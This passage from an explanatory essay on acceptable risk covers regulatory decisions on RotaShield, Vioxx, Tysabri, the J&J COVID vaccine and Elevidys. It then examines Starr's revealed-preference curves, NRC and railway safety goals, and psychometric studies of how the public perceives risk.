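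Casey Mulligan, another Chicago economist, used Peltzman's method in 2022 and concluded that approving COVID-19 vaccines quickly had produced enormous net benefits. Neither this nor the work on deadlines shows that Congress was wrong to require proof of effectiveness, because the fees funded faster review of the evidence and the vaccine makers still ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers.

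### The first rotavirus vaccine

Rotavirus causes diarrhoea and vomiting and infects almost every child in the world by the age of five. Children die of it when they lose too much fluid, which a hospital can usually replace. In the 1990s it put about 55,000 American children in hospital each year and killed 20 to 40. Worldwide it killed about 600,000 a year, according to VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*.

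The FDA approved the first rotavirus vaccine, Wyeth's RotaShield, in August 1998. In trials it had prevented 80 to 100 percent of severe cases. Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it, compared with one of 4,633 infants who received a placebo. With so few cases, the difference could easily have been due to chance, and the FDA settled for listing the condition on the label as a possible side effect.

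By July 1999 the reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants, and the CDC advised doctors to suspend use of RotaShield, according to its *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*. About 15 cases would have occurred without the vaccine, but officials knew that doctors fail to report many cases. Investigators then compared vaccinated and unvaccinated infants and estimated that the vaccine caused one or two additional cases for every 10,000 infants, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. In October the CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation and Wyeth took the vaccine off the market.

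A committee of the National Academies later used the case to illustrate how the FDA might compare keeping a vaccine on the market with withdrawing it. The committee assumed that three million of the four million American infants born each year would get the vaccine, that it would protect 90 percent of them, and that one in 7,000 would get intussusception from it. About 1.3 percent of those cases would be fatal. The committee expected about 15 deaths a year with the vaccine on the market, 10 from rotavirus and 5 or 6 from the vaccine, compared with 30 a year without it.

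On these figures, RotaShield prevented more deaths than it caused even in the United States, and it also prevented almost 37,000 hospital stays a year. The margin in deaths was small and uncertain. If rotavirus killed only 20 American children a year, and the vaccine's risks were at the top of the committee's range, it would have prevented about 13 or 14 deaths and caused 12.

The same calculation gives very different results elsewhere. The table shows the results for a million vaccinated infants in three places. The second is a poor country where rotavirus kills one child in 200, as it did in some places at the time. The third is an imaginary rich country where rotavirus kills only one child in a million.

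| Per million vaccinated infants | United States | Poor country | Imaginary rich country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without the vaccine | 7.5 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Share of these that the vaccine prevents | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Deaths prevented | 6.8 | 3,000 | 0.9 |
| Cases of intussusception caused | 143 | 143 | 143 |
| Share of those cases that are fatal | 1.3% | 25% | 1.3% |
| Deaths caused | 1.9 | 36 | 1.9 |
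| Net deaths | −4.9 | −2,964 | +1 |

The vaccine is far more dangerous in the poor country, because fewer children with a blocked bowel reach a surgeon in time, but it also does by far the most good there. In the imaginary rich country it would kill slightly more children than it saved, though it would still keep many out of hospital.

The bioethicist Charles Weijer made this argument soon after the withdrawal. In his worst case, RotaShield would have killed 2,000 to 3,000 children a year in developing countries, where rotavirus was killing about 600,000. He called it "imperialistic" to apply the American standard there. No vaccine would have prevented all 600,000 deaths, but RotaShield would have had to prevent only one in 200 of them to make up for the 3,000 it might have caused.

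Doctors who replied to Weijer in the *BMJ* mostly agreed, but wanted more data. Walker, Akramuzzaman and Lanata (2001), in *Future of research into rotavirus vaccine*, cited an estimate that, at a dollar a dose and 60 percent effectiveness, vaccination in a poor country would cost $16 to $31 per year of life saved. In a letter printed with theirs, Irene Pérez-Schael, who had tested RotaShield in Venezuela, complained that Latin American politicians did not see that doing nothing also has consequences. About one Venezuelan infant in 6,000 died of rotavirus, so even with the table's pessimistic assumptions for a poor country, the vaccine would have prevented about 100 deaths in Venezuela for every 36 it caused.

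The best argument for caution was that nobody had tested RotaShield in Africa or Asia, where other oral vaccines had worked less well. Pérez-Schael wanted a trial in a country with many rotavirus deaths. But Wyeth had stopped making the vaccine, and health ministers would have struggled to explain giving children a product that Americans had rejected.

Jason Schwartz examined transcripts of American officials' meetings and interviewed six former CDC officials and advisers for *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012). He found that those involved foresaw the effects abroad but did not intend them, and that concern for public confidence in vaccines in general, amid several unrelated scares, significantly influenced the decision.

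Protecting confidence in vaccines could have been a sound reason in the United States, where only about 15 lives a year were at stake and even a small drop in vaccination against measles or whooping cough might have led to more deaths than that. Some parents would have been especially angry about a death from a vaccine, since people often judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from failing to act. But this was a guess about public opinion, and the National Academies committee left it out of its calculation because including it would have required many more assumptions. Far more lives were at stake abroad. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011) put rotavirus deaths in Africa and Asia at about 500,000 a year. If a vaccination programme there had prevented only a tenth of them, each year of delay would have meant 50,000 more deaths.

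Two replacements, Merck's RotaTeq and GSK's Rotarix, reached the market by 2006. Merck tested RotaTeq on more than 69,000 infants and GSK tested Rotarix on more than 63,000, mainly to rule out intussusception. Neither company found an increase in the condition. A Merck scientist told VAX Report that the problem was probably specific to RotaShield.

This turned out to be wrong. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination*, by Clark, Tate and colleagues (2019), combined later studies and found that the risk of intussusception was about six times its normal level in the week after the first dose. Because the condition is rare, this still meant few cases. *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases in low- to middle-income countries* describes a Mexican study that found three or four additional cases per 100,000 infants. About half the infants in each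 company's trial received the vaccine, so at that rate the researchers could have expected only about one additional case per trial.

This time regulators kept the vaccines. Clark and colleagues estimated that vaccinating infants in 135 low- and middle-income countries could prevent about 74,000 deaths among children born in a single year and cause 201, or one for every 369 prevented. Even with pessimistic assumptions about access to hospitals, vaccination would prevent 168 deaths for each one it caused. The WHO had already advised countries with many rotavirus deaths to drop the manufacturers' age limits, which were meant to reduce the risk of intussusception. The limits excluded many infants who came late for their vaccinations, and in an earlier model, vaccinating them prevented 154 deaths for each one it caused.

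### Three other decisions

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 as an arthritis treatment that was easier on the stomach. In a trial of 8,076 patients, 2.1 of every 100 patients treated with Vioxx for a year had an ulcer, a bleed or a similar problem, compared with 4.5 on the older drug naproxen. But 0.4 percent of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those on naproxen. Merck said this was because naproxen protects the heart.

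A later trial ruled out that explanation by comparing Vioxx with a placebo. Patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 people a year, compared with 0.78 on the placebo, so the drug caused about one extra event for every 140 people who took it for a year. Merck withdrew it in September 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, many of them fatal.

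Doctors stopped using RotaShield in less than a year, while Vioxx stayed on sale for more than five. Intussusception is rare enough for a few cases to attract attention, but heart attacks are so common among older people that no individual case pointed to Vioxx. The FDA's advisers still voted 17 to 15 in February 2005 that Vioxx could return with restrictions, because some patients got relief from it that they couldn't get elsewhere, but Merck never brought it back.

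Natalizumab, which Biogen and Elan sold as Tysabri, did return to the market. It slows multiple sclerosis, a disease that damages the nerves and often disables people. The FDA approved it in November 2004, but the companies suspended sales three months later because some patients had developed an often fatal brain infection. Investigators confirmed three cases, two of them fatal, and put the risk at about one in 1,000 for patients treated for an average of 18 months.

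That was several times the rate of intussusception with RotaShield, and the infection was much deadlier. But in a two-year trial, disability worsened in 17 percent of patients on natalizumab and 29 percent on a placebo. Among 1,000 patients, the drug would spare about 120 from getting worse, and about one would get the infection. Many patients told the FDA they would take that risk. In June 2006 the agency let the drug back on the market, but only for patients who enrolled in a monitoring programme.

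Doctors later learned to predict which patients were most at risk. By early 2012, 212 of roughly 99,600 patients had developed the infection, and 46 of them had died. Gary Bloomgren and colleagues estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the risk was less than one in 10,000 for patients whose blood showed no sign of the virus responsible, and about one in 90 for those with all the known risk factors. The average risk of two in 1,000 would have misled patients in both groups.

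The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine in February 2021. On 13 April, federal officials recommended a pause after six women among nearly seven million recipients developed rare blood clots. They lifted the pause ten days later, by which time they knew of 15 cases and three deaths. The CDC estimated that a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would cause about seven cases of clotting, while preventing 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19. Older women would benefit far more and had a lower risk of clots.

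That comparison was with no vaccine. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines didn't cause these clots, and once Americans could easily get them, Johnson & Johnson's offered little extra benefit. In May 2022 the FDA limited it mainly to adults who couldn't take another COVID-19 vaccine or would otherwise refuse vaccination. By then the agency had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths, or about one death for every two million doses. The risk of clotting had not changed much since the pause, so a country that couldn't get enough of the other vaccines would still have had good reason to use Johnson & Johnson's.

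### Elevidys

In 2025 two teenage boys died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, a gene therapy made by Sarepta Therapeutics for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The disease mostly affects boys and destroys their muscles. They usually lose the ability to walk by their early teens and die young. Elevidys uses a virus to carry a shortened version of a missing gene into the muscles. The single dose costs $3.2 million, according to Reuters (2025).

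The evidence that Elevidys works was weak. In its main trial, boys who received it did not do significantly better than those on a placebo on the primary measure of movement, although some secondary measures looked better. In 2024 a senior FDA official, Peter Marks, overruled the agency's reviewers and widened the approval. Boys who could no longer walk were covered by an accelerated approval, which relied on how much protein the new gene produced.

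Both boys who died belonged to that group. Sarepta reported the death of a 16-year-old in March, according to Xtalks' *FDA Places New Restrictions on Sarepta’s Elevidys Gene Therapy* (2025), and by June the FDA was investigating a second death. The company stopped supplying Elevidys to patients who couldn't walk. In July it briefly stopped all American shipments at the FDA's request, then resumed them for patients who could walk.

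In November 2025 the FDA added a boxed warning about fatal liver failure and limited the therapy to patients aged four and over who can still walk. Patients should have weekly liver tests for at least three months. Sarepta must also follow about 200 patients for at least a year. That study will measure common liver injuries well, but it is too small to estimate the risk of death precisely. Even if no patients died, the true risk could still be as high as 1.5 percent.

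The restriction is easier to justify than the withdrawal of RotaShield, because the deaths were certain while the benefit was uncertain. Still, a boy who can no longer walk has few other options, though nobody can undo the treatment if it starts to damage his liver. Sarepta planned to test whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, makes Elevidys safer, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. By July 2026, when the company appointed a new chief executive, sales of Elevidys were falling and competitors were emerging (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

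## Does the death toll of legal products show what risk is acceptable in a new one?

People who defend a new technology by pointing to the deaths from cars or alcohol rarely set out their reasoning in full. Step by step, it runs roughly like this:

1. Society accepts cars, tobacco and alcohol, although each of them kills more than 35,000 Americans a year.
2. If society accepts a product, the deaths it causes are a reasonable price for what it offers.
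3. The new technology kills fewer people than those products, or offers more in return.
4. Society should hold new products to the same standard as old ones.
5. So society should accept the new technology.

Society accepts cars, tobacco and alcohol in the sense that they are legal and common. That doesn't show that their benefits justify the deaths, and their legal history is poor evidence that anyone decided they do. No regulator approved the car, Congress has forbidden the FDA to ban cigarettes, and many of the people who voted to end Prohibition did so to reduce crime. Using these death tolls to set an acceptable risk for a new product therefore requires a way to infer which risks people approve of from the ones they live with. The American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to find one in 1969.

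### Starr's curves

Starr's paper in *Science*, "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", starts from the idea that societies find a balance between benefit and risk by trial and error. If so, accident statistics record what people prefer. Ashenfelter and Greenstone later applied this inference, called revealed preference, to speed limits. Starr had to assume that accident records were good enough to show consistent patterns, and that preferences last long enough to guide later decisions.

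He measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure. For activities that he classed as voluntary, such as hunting, skiing, smoking and private flying, he measured the benefit by what the average participant spent. For involuntary ones, such as living with electric power, he estimated how much the technology added to a person's income. When he plotted risk against benefit, the risk that people put up with seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit:

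R = k × B³

On this formula, people will put up with eight times the risk for twice the benefit. For the same benefit, they seemed to tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. Starr also noticed that the risk of car travel had settled slightly below the average risk of dying from disease, which is about one death per million hours of life. He thought this probably reflected society's true judgement of how much risk was acceptable.

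Other writers began to quote these results as if they were laws of behaviour. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and got different exponents.

| Data | Starr's exponent | Otway and Cohen's exponent | Increase in risk when the benefit doubles, on Otway and Cohen's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary activities | 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities | 3 | About 6 | About 64 times |
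| Miners' pay and accidents | 3 | About 1 | About 2 times |

The result for miners changed because Starr had compared accident rates with total wages. A miner in a mine with no accident risk would still have earned about $2 an hour for the work in 1967. Once Otway and Cohen subtracted that base pay, the remaining pay rose roughly in line with the risk. Even this relationship is doubtful, since large coal mines generally paid better than small ones and had fewer accidents.

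Starr's line for involuntary risks rested on only four points: cars, airlines, electricity and natural disasters. Disasters have no benefit, so he had placed that point arbitrarily. Otway and Cohen dropped it and fitted their line to the other three, but warned that so few points can't really support a curve. Moving any one of them would change the result.

Starr's data point for electricity depends heavily on how the benefit is estimated. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 a year for each American, by estimating how much the economy would shrink without it. Otway and Cohen noted that the entire output of the electricity, gas and sanitary industries came to about $100 a person. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, this tenfold difference in benefit becomes a thousandfold difference in acceptable risk, which is as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary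 and involuntary activities.

The size of the gap also depends on the level of benefit at which it is measured, because Otway and Cohen's two fitted lines cross. They agreed that people care about control and being able to avoid a danger, but considered any particular number speculative. Starr's categories are debatable too. He counted smoking as a voluntary risk and cars as an involuntary one, but addicted smokers might say they have little choice, and weekend drivers might say they choose to drive.

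Car travel became about seven times as common over a period in which disposable incomes rose about fourfold after inflation. Many people may have started driving because they could afford to, so the growth in driving doesn't show that they were waiting for the risk to fall to the level of the risk from disease.

Starr had been more careful than many of the people who cited him. In a 1970 letter to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, who had criticised the paper in a newspaper column, he wrote that he had "made no attempt to establish or advocate social value criteria". He had only described past trade-offs. By 1981, however, he was proposing a standard. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, he suggested that the risk from a nuclear plant should be no higher than the everyday risks people normally accept, or about one death a year for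 every 10,000 people. That is close to the current risk of dying on American roads. A technology that exposed every American to a yearly risk of one in 10,000 would kill about 34,000 people a year.

### Bootstrapping

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned psychologists and decision analysts to write a guide to such methods, *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980). The guide calls any attempt to find a standard for future decisions in past ones "bootstrapping". Starr's curves are one example. Another is the kind of list that the physicist Richard Wilson published in 1979, of activities that each raise a person's chance of death by one in a million, such as smoking 1.4 cigarettes or spending six minutes in a canoe.

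The main objection to bootstrapping is that people put up with many things they don't approve of. They may have no affordable alternative, or no power to change the rules. An American who drives to work because there is no bus prefers driving to unemployment, but that is little evidence that the number of road deaths is acceptable. In a 1978 survey by members of the same group of psychologists, many respondents thought the existing risks of common technologies were too high. Britain's HSE allows for this by calling the risks in its middle region "tolerable" rather than "acceptable".

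People also made many of these choices without knowing the danger. Americans were already buying about 3,500 cigarettes per adult a year by 1950, when the first large studies linked smoking to lung cancer. Otway and Cohen point out that accident and death records show how dangerous an activity was, not how dangerous people believed it to be. If smokers in 1945 thought cigarettes were harmless, we can't infer from their habit how much risk they would have accepted for the pleasure.

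Comparing each new product with cars also ignores the risks that people already bear. Suppose regulators allowed every product that killed no more than a twentieth as many people as cars do. Each could kill about 1,800 Americans a year, and its makers could truthfully say that this was small by comparison. Twenty such products could together kill as many people as cars do, yet the twentieth would compare as favourably with cars as the first.

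Bootstrapping has some merit because it uses decisions with real consequences, unlike survey answers. The inference is stronger when people knew the danger, had good alternatives and could change their minds. Many moderate drinkers meet those conditions, but few teenage smokers ever did.

Of the four products, medicines are the only one for which officials routinely decide that the benefits justify the deaths. Anyone who uses medicines as a precedent for knowingly approving a deadly product would also have to accept the standard of proof that drugs must meet.

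Fischhoff and his colleagues concluded that no single number can express the risk a society finds acceptable, because people choose between courses of action and risk is only one feature of each. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) gives everyday examples. A driver may take more risk to pass a slow car, or less by waiting until well after the bars close to go home, and the same person can reasonably do both. The EPA surveyed the risks Americans face and the standards various institutions apply, and it also found no level of risk that was acceptable in every case. It listed other considerations, including whether the harm is reversible, whether people chose the risk or are compensated for it, and what the alternatives are.

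Fischhoff proposed instead that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He contrasted a middle-aged worker who chooses a cheap house beside the factory gate with a child whose parents couldn't afford to move when the factory opened. A rule that caps each person's risk at one in a million treats them alike, though only the worker gains much in return.

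Taken literally, the test would let one unlucky person block almost any technology, and Fischhoff allows for compensation and modest compromises. The test is still a useful check on comparisons with legal products, because a new product can kill fewer people than alcohol and still mostly kill people who get nothing from it.

### Fewer deaths than what?

Claims that a new technology kills fewer people than an existing one often compare total deaths. A hypothetical new product with a million American users might kill 500 of them a year. Cars kill about 73 times as many people, but nearly everyone uses or encounters them. The yearly risk of death is one in 2,000 for a user of the new product and about one in 9,300 for an American exposed to traffic, so the new product is more than four times as dangerous to the people exposed to it. Its death toll will also grow if more people use it.

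A lower risk per user saves lives only if the new product replaces something worse. Suppose an old product kills 100 of every million users a year and a new one kills 40. Each million people who switch will mean 60 fewer deaths a year, while each million who would otherwise have used neither will mean 40 more. The new product therefore saves lives overall if it attracts fewer than 1.5 new users for every person who switches. If a product replaces none of those it is compared with, their death tolls are irrelevant to this calculation, and the deaths it causes are offset only by any it prevents in other ways.

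### Existing risk as a yardstick for regulators

Some regulators do use existing risks to judge new technologies, but more narrowly. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission came under pressure to say how safe a nuclear plant should be. Its advisory committee proposed the first numerical safety goals in 1980. The commission published its own draft in 1982, revised it for a two-year trial in 1983 and adopted a final policy in 1986.

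Under that policy, the risk that a reactor accident will promptly kill an average person living within a mile of the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of their risk of dying in all other accidents. A parallel objective limits the risk of cancer death to 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes of cancer. In the 1980s about one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, so the limit for prompt deaths was about one in two million a year. Many in the industry had argued for a limit of one percent.

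The NRC wanted nearby residents to bear "no significant additional risk", and it used the risk of everyday accidents to decide how much would be significant. It did not need to assume that Americans approved of those accidents. Setting the limit at a small fraction of that risk also makes risks from new technologies add up more slowly, since it would take a thousand technologies at the limit to double a person's chance of dying in an accident.

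However, a limit based on existing deaths can rise when those deaths rise. Accidents killed about 40 of every 100,000 Americans in 1986 and about 66 in 2023, an increase due largely to drug overdoses. If the NRC recalculated its limit from the later figure, a reactor could be about two-thirds more dangerous and still pass, though nothing about reactors or their neighbours had changed.

Under the policy, the risk to society from nuclear plants should also be no greater than the risk from other practical ways of generating electricity. In 1980 the advisory committee used an estimate that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. It proposed that a nuclear plant producing the same amount of electricity should cause no more than 10 delayed deaths from cancer, and preferably fewer than two. Coal plants are a much better comparison than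 cars or cigarettes, because coal and nuclear plants provide the same benefit and one can replace the other.

A yardstick like this can become a reason to stop improving. The 1982 draft called for the risk to society to be as low as reasonably achievable, but the 1983 version left this out and ruled out further cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all the objectives. HSE, by contrast, expects operators to keep making reasonable improvements even when the risk is below its upper limit. The safety goals were a policy, not a regulation, as NRC explains, but they influenced decisions about whether to require changes at existing plants. The agency may now go further in the same direction. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency planned to remove the requirement to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" from its radiation rules,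 while keeping its scientific model of the risk.

European railways use a closer comparison. Their safety standard, EN 50126, describes a French principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "on the whole at least as good"). A new rail system must be at least as safe overall as an equivalent system already in service. A driverless metro could trap more passengers in its doors than the old trains did if it prevented enough collisions to make up for it. If each new system is a little safer than the last, the required level of safety rises over time.

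The same document describes a German method that directly addresses the accumulated risk from several technical systems. It starts from the age group with the lowest death rate, older children and young teenagers, of whom about two in 10,000 die each year. A single system may add no more than about one death in 100,000 a year, or 5 percent of that rate. The method assumes that up to 20 systems may affect one person, so together they could at most double the risk.

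Under European Union law, a railway company may justify a significant change by comparing it with a similar system already in use, but only if the older system has an acceptable safety record, would still be approved today, and does a similar job in similar conditions. By these criteria, cigarettes would fail as a reference for almost any new product, because no regulator would approve them now and few products do the same job.

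### "Cigarettes would be banned if someone invented them today"

Some people start from the same facts as the defenders of new technology but reach the opposite conclusion. They think cigarettes are legal only because they are old, so they see the death toll from smoking as a warning about what happens when society lets a dangerous product become established.

American law exempts older tobacco products from the health test that newer ones must pass, and a newly invented cigarette would have little chance of passing it. In 1992, what is now the European Union banned oral tobacco of the kind Swedes call snus but left cigarettes on sale. Users put snus under the lip, so it produces no smoke and is far less deadly than cigarettes. Sweden won an exemption when it joined in 1995. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban in 2004, partly because snus was new to the markets of the other member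 states. Sweden now has the union's lowest smoking rate, and snus is probably one reason.

Peter Huber, an American engineer and lawyer, argued in 1983 that regulators make this mistake systematically. The maker of a new drug or pesticide often has to prove that it is safe before selling it, whereas the agency usually has to prove that a product already on the market is dangerous. Huber compared officials who handle new risks to gatekeepers and those who handle old ones to exorcists, and thought the gatekeepers had the easier job. As a result, dangerous old products stay on the market while safer replacements wait for permission. In 1982, Howard Gruenspecht described a similar effect of American emission limits for new cars. The limits raised the price of new cars, so some people kept their older, dirtier ones for longer.

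Huber's argument is strong when the new product substitutes for the old one. It doesn't support a product that creates a new risk, and regulators often can't tell in advance which kind a product will be. E-cigarettes turned out to be both, since some smokers used them to quit and some teenagers took up nicotine through them.

Showing that two products receive inconsistent treatment does not show which treatment is wrong. In January 2009, David Nutt, a psychiatrist who chaired the British government's advisory council on drugs, published a well-known comparison of ecstasy and horse riding in the *Journal of Psychopharmacology*. He described the harms of an addiction called "equasy", then revealed that he meant riding. Parents paid for their children to ride, while possessing ecstasy could bring a prison sentence. Yet Nutt estimated that riding causes serious harm about once in every 350 outings,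 and ecstasy about once in every 10,000 times somebody takes it.

Nutt wanted politicians to explain why they treated the risk of riding so differently from the risk of ecstasy. He did not want to ban riding. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, rebuked him for making light of drugs, and her successor dismissed him that October after he publicly ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than ecstasy and cannabis.

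Nutt's estimates were rough, and they compared one ride with one occasion of drug use, which may last much longer. The ban on ecstasy could also push its figures either way, because it may reduce the number of users but leaves them taking pills of unknown strength from illegal dealers. Even so, his comparison was a fair challenge to anyone who defended the drug laws purely on grounds of physical risk. They could answer by pointing to some other difference, relaxing the law on ecstasy or restricting riding, but the figures alone don't show which is best.

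In a 2006 paper in *Ethics*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for status quo bias, an unjustified preference for existing arrangements. The test is to ask someone who thinks raising some quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be bad too. Anyone who says yes should be able to explain why the present level is close to the best. If they can't, status quo bias is the most likely cause of their view. Bostrom and Ord were writing about whether to enhance human intelligence, but the test also works well for speed limits. A driver who opposes cutting a limit from 65 to 55 mph to save lives, and also opposes raising it to 75 to save time, should have a reason to think 65 strikes the right balance.

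Suppose a plant disease destroyed all the world's tobacco, and after a few years all smokers had got over withdrawal and all tobacco farmers had found other work. If scientists then discovered some surviving seeds, few governments would want to replant. This suggests that the best reasons for keeping cigarettes legal are about the harm of getting rid of them and have little to do with the benefits of smoking. If a useful medicine disappeared in the same way, people would want it back. Most people would probably want cars and alcohol back too, though they might want the cars to be slower.

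Bostrom and Ord accept that someone can pass their test by giving a good reason, such as the cost or danger of making the change. Some such reasons justify stricter rules for new products.

### Reasons to be stricter with the new

A government can consistently allow an old product and refuse a new one that is equally deadly and equally enjoyable, partly because people already depend on the old one. A town built around driving can't give up cars without great hardship, and a heavy smoker can't easily give up nicotine. Refusing a product that nobody uses yet causes no such hardship, although people lose whatever good it would have done. That dependence is a reason to protect existing users, but it doesn't justify selling the product to the next generation. Britain's ban on tobacco sales by year of birth follows that logic.

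Reversibility matters for a similar reason. A regulator who refuses a product can usually approve it later, but an approved product may be hard to ban once millions of customers and a wealthy industry oppose the ban. This favours caution when a product is likely to be addictive or to change how people live. The case for caution is weaker when officials can withdraw the product in a few weeks, as they did with RotaShield, and reversibility can even favour approval if the product saves lives.

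The early years are also the easiest time to change a product's design. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. The following year several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning, and in 1925 its supplier suspended sales. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban in 1926, but urged the government to keep studying the danger. Few cars needed the fuel at the time, and engineers already knew of alternatives such as alcohol. Within decades, refineries and engines worldwide relied on lead. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

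In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge observed that while a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change, and that by the time people do know, changing it has become slow and expensive. Regulators can ease this problem by letting a product spread gradually, requiring its makers to report deaths, and deciding in advance what evidence would lead to a redesign or withdrawal. These conditions are harder to impose on cars or alcohol now, which is a fair reason to ask more of a new product than anyone asked of those two.

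None of this justifies keeping off the market a product that is clearly safer than the one it would replace. If most buyers would otherwise use the older product, each year of delay adds to the deaths from it.

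## Why does the public tolerate some deaths and not others?

Many people object to a new product even when it would kill fewer people than the one it replaces. Psychologists have studied such reactions since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to rate dangers or to choose between hypothetical ones. They have found that the number of deaths only partly explains how people react.

### The League of Women Voters study

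Starr inferred which risks people accept from how they behave. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published a study that asked people directly. The 76 participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, and some of their husbands. One group rated 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power, for their risk of death, and the other rated the same 30 for their benefits to society. Each participant gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant an item was twenty times as risky or beneficial as the lowest.

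In 2013 two psychologists at Columbia University put the same questions to 75 Americans recruited online (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016, *What makes risk acceptable*). The table gives both sets of scores, using antibiotics because they were the closest item on the list to prescription drugs in general. The last column shows how much dread people said each item inspires, from 1 to 7.

| | Risk, 1978 | Benefit, 1978 | Risk, 2013 | Benefit, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
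|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 247 | 187 | 50 | 60 | 2.56 |
| Smoking | 189 | 20 | 56 | 13 | 2.69 |
| Alcoholic drinks | 161 | 41 | 39 | 20 | 2.06 |
| Prescription antibiotics | 30 | 209 | 20 | 62 | 2.29 |
| Nuclear power | 250 | 52 | 64 | 58 | 5.28 |

The order within each column is more informative than the size of the scores, because people could use any numbers above 10 and those in 2013 used a much narrower range. The fall from 247 to 50 therefore doesn't mean that cars came to seem five times safer. In the 1978 study, nuclear power had the highest risk score of all 30 items, just ahead of cars, and antibiotics were close to the bottom.

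The League members typically guessed that nuclear power killed about 20 people in a normal year, the lowest figure for anything on the list, but they worried about an exceptional year. *Rating the Risks*, by three of the same psychologists, reports that almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. But that number left out later deaths from cancer, and a review committee concluded in 1978 that the study had understated its uncertainty. The public's estimates look too high, but the official figure was too uncertain to show by how much.

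Some of the ratings reflected factual mistakes. *Lesson 2 Background Notes* compares the League members' guesses with the technical estimates of the time. The members thought smoking killed 6,900 Americans a year, when the estimate was 150,000, and that alcohol killed 12,000, when it was 100,000. Their guess for cars was much closer, at 28,000 deaths against an actual 50,000, which helps to explain why they rated driving as riskier than smoking. A group of risk experts, whose ratings closely followed the death statistics, ranked nuclear power only 20th out of 30.

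### Dread and unfamiliarity

The participants also rated every item on nine characteristics, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it is new, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, and whether people can think about it calmly. Many of these ratings were correlated. Risks that people saw as voluntary, for example, also tended to seem controllable and well understood. The psychologists therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many related measurements, and found that two were enough to summarize the ratings.

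Studies of how people judge risks describe two main factors, dread and unfamiliarity. The exact make-up of dread varies between studies, but a risk usually scores high on it if it is uncontrollable, likely to be fatal and able to kill many people at once. Unfamiliarity, or "unknown risk", covers dangers that are new, slow to appear and poorly understood by the people exposed to them. In the early studies, nuclear power was at or near the bad end of nearly every scale.

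Dread seems to matter more. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it. By 2013 cars, smoking, alcohol and antibiotics all had dread scores below 3, although three of the four killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Americans every year. They mostly kill one or a few people at a time, in familiar ways, and users feel they have some control.

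People can give an activity a low dread score without approving of the deaths it causes. In the 1978 study, about half the judgements were that an activity should be safer, 40 percent that its risk was acceptable, and 10 percent that it could be riskier. This counts against Starr's assumption that society had already found roughly the right balance. The participants agreed with him, but only weakly, that greater benefits justify greater risks.

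### What changed by 2013

The order of the 30 items had changed surprisingly little in almost 40 years. Agreement between the two studies' rankings was 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Dread and unfamiliarity together accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the nine characteristics, compared with 80 percent in 1978. Dread had become more important and now included whether the risk was voluntary and controllable.

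By 2013, handguns had replaced nuclear power as the item with the highest risk score. Nuclear power had been an outlier on unfamiliarity but now ranked only tenth, and people thought it nearly as beneficial as cars. They now considered smoking riskier than driving, which fits the death tolls better. Flying had become less dreaded. Vaccines had become more dreaded and less familiar, although their overall risk rating was still low.

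The share of judgements that a risk was acceptable rose from 40 to 66 percent, while the share calling for more safety fell from 50 to 26 percent. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of the activities had become safer, but the League members may also have been unusually demanding. Some of the later answers are hard to believe. On average, the people who had rated risks wanted skiing to be about twelve times safer but were largely content with the risk from handguns.

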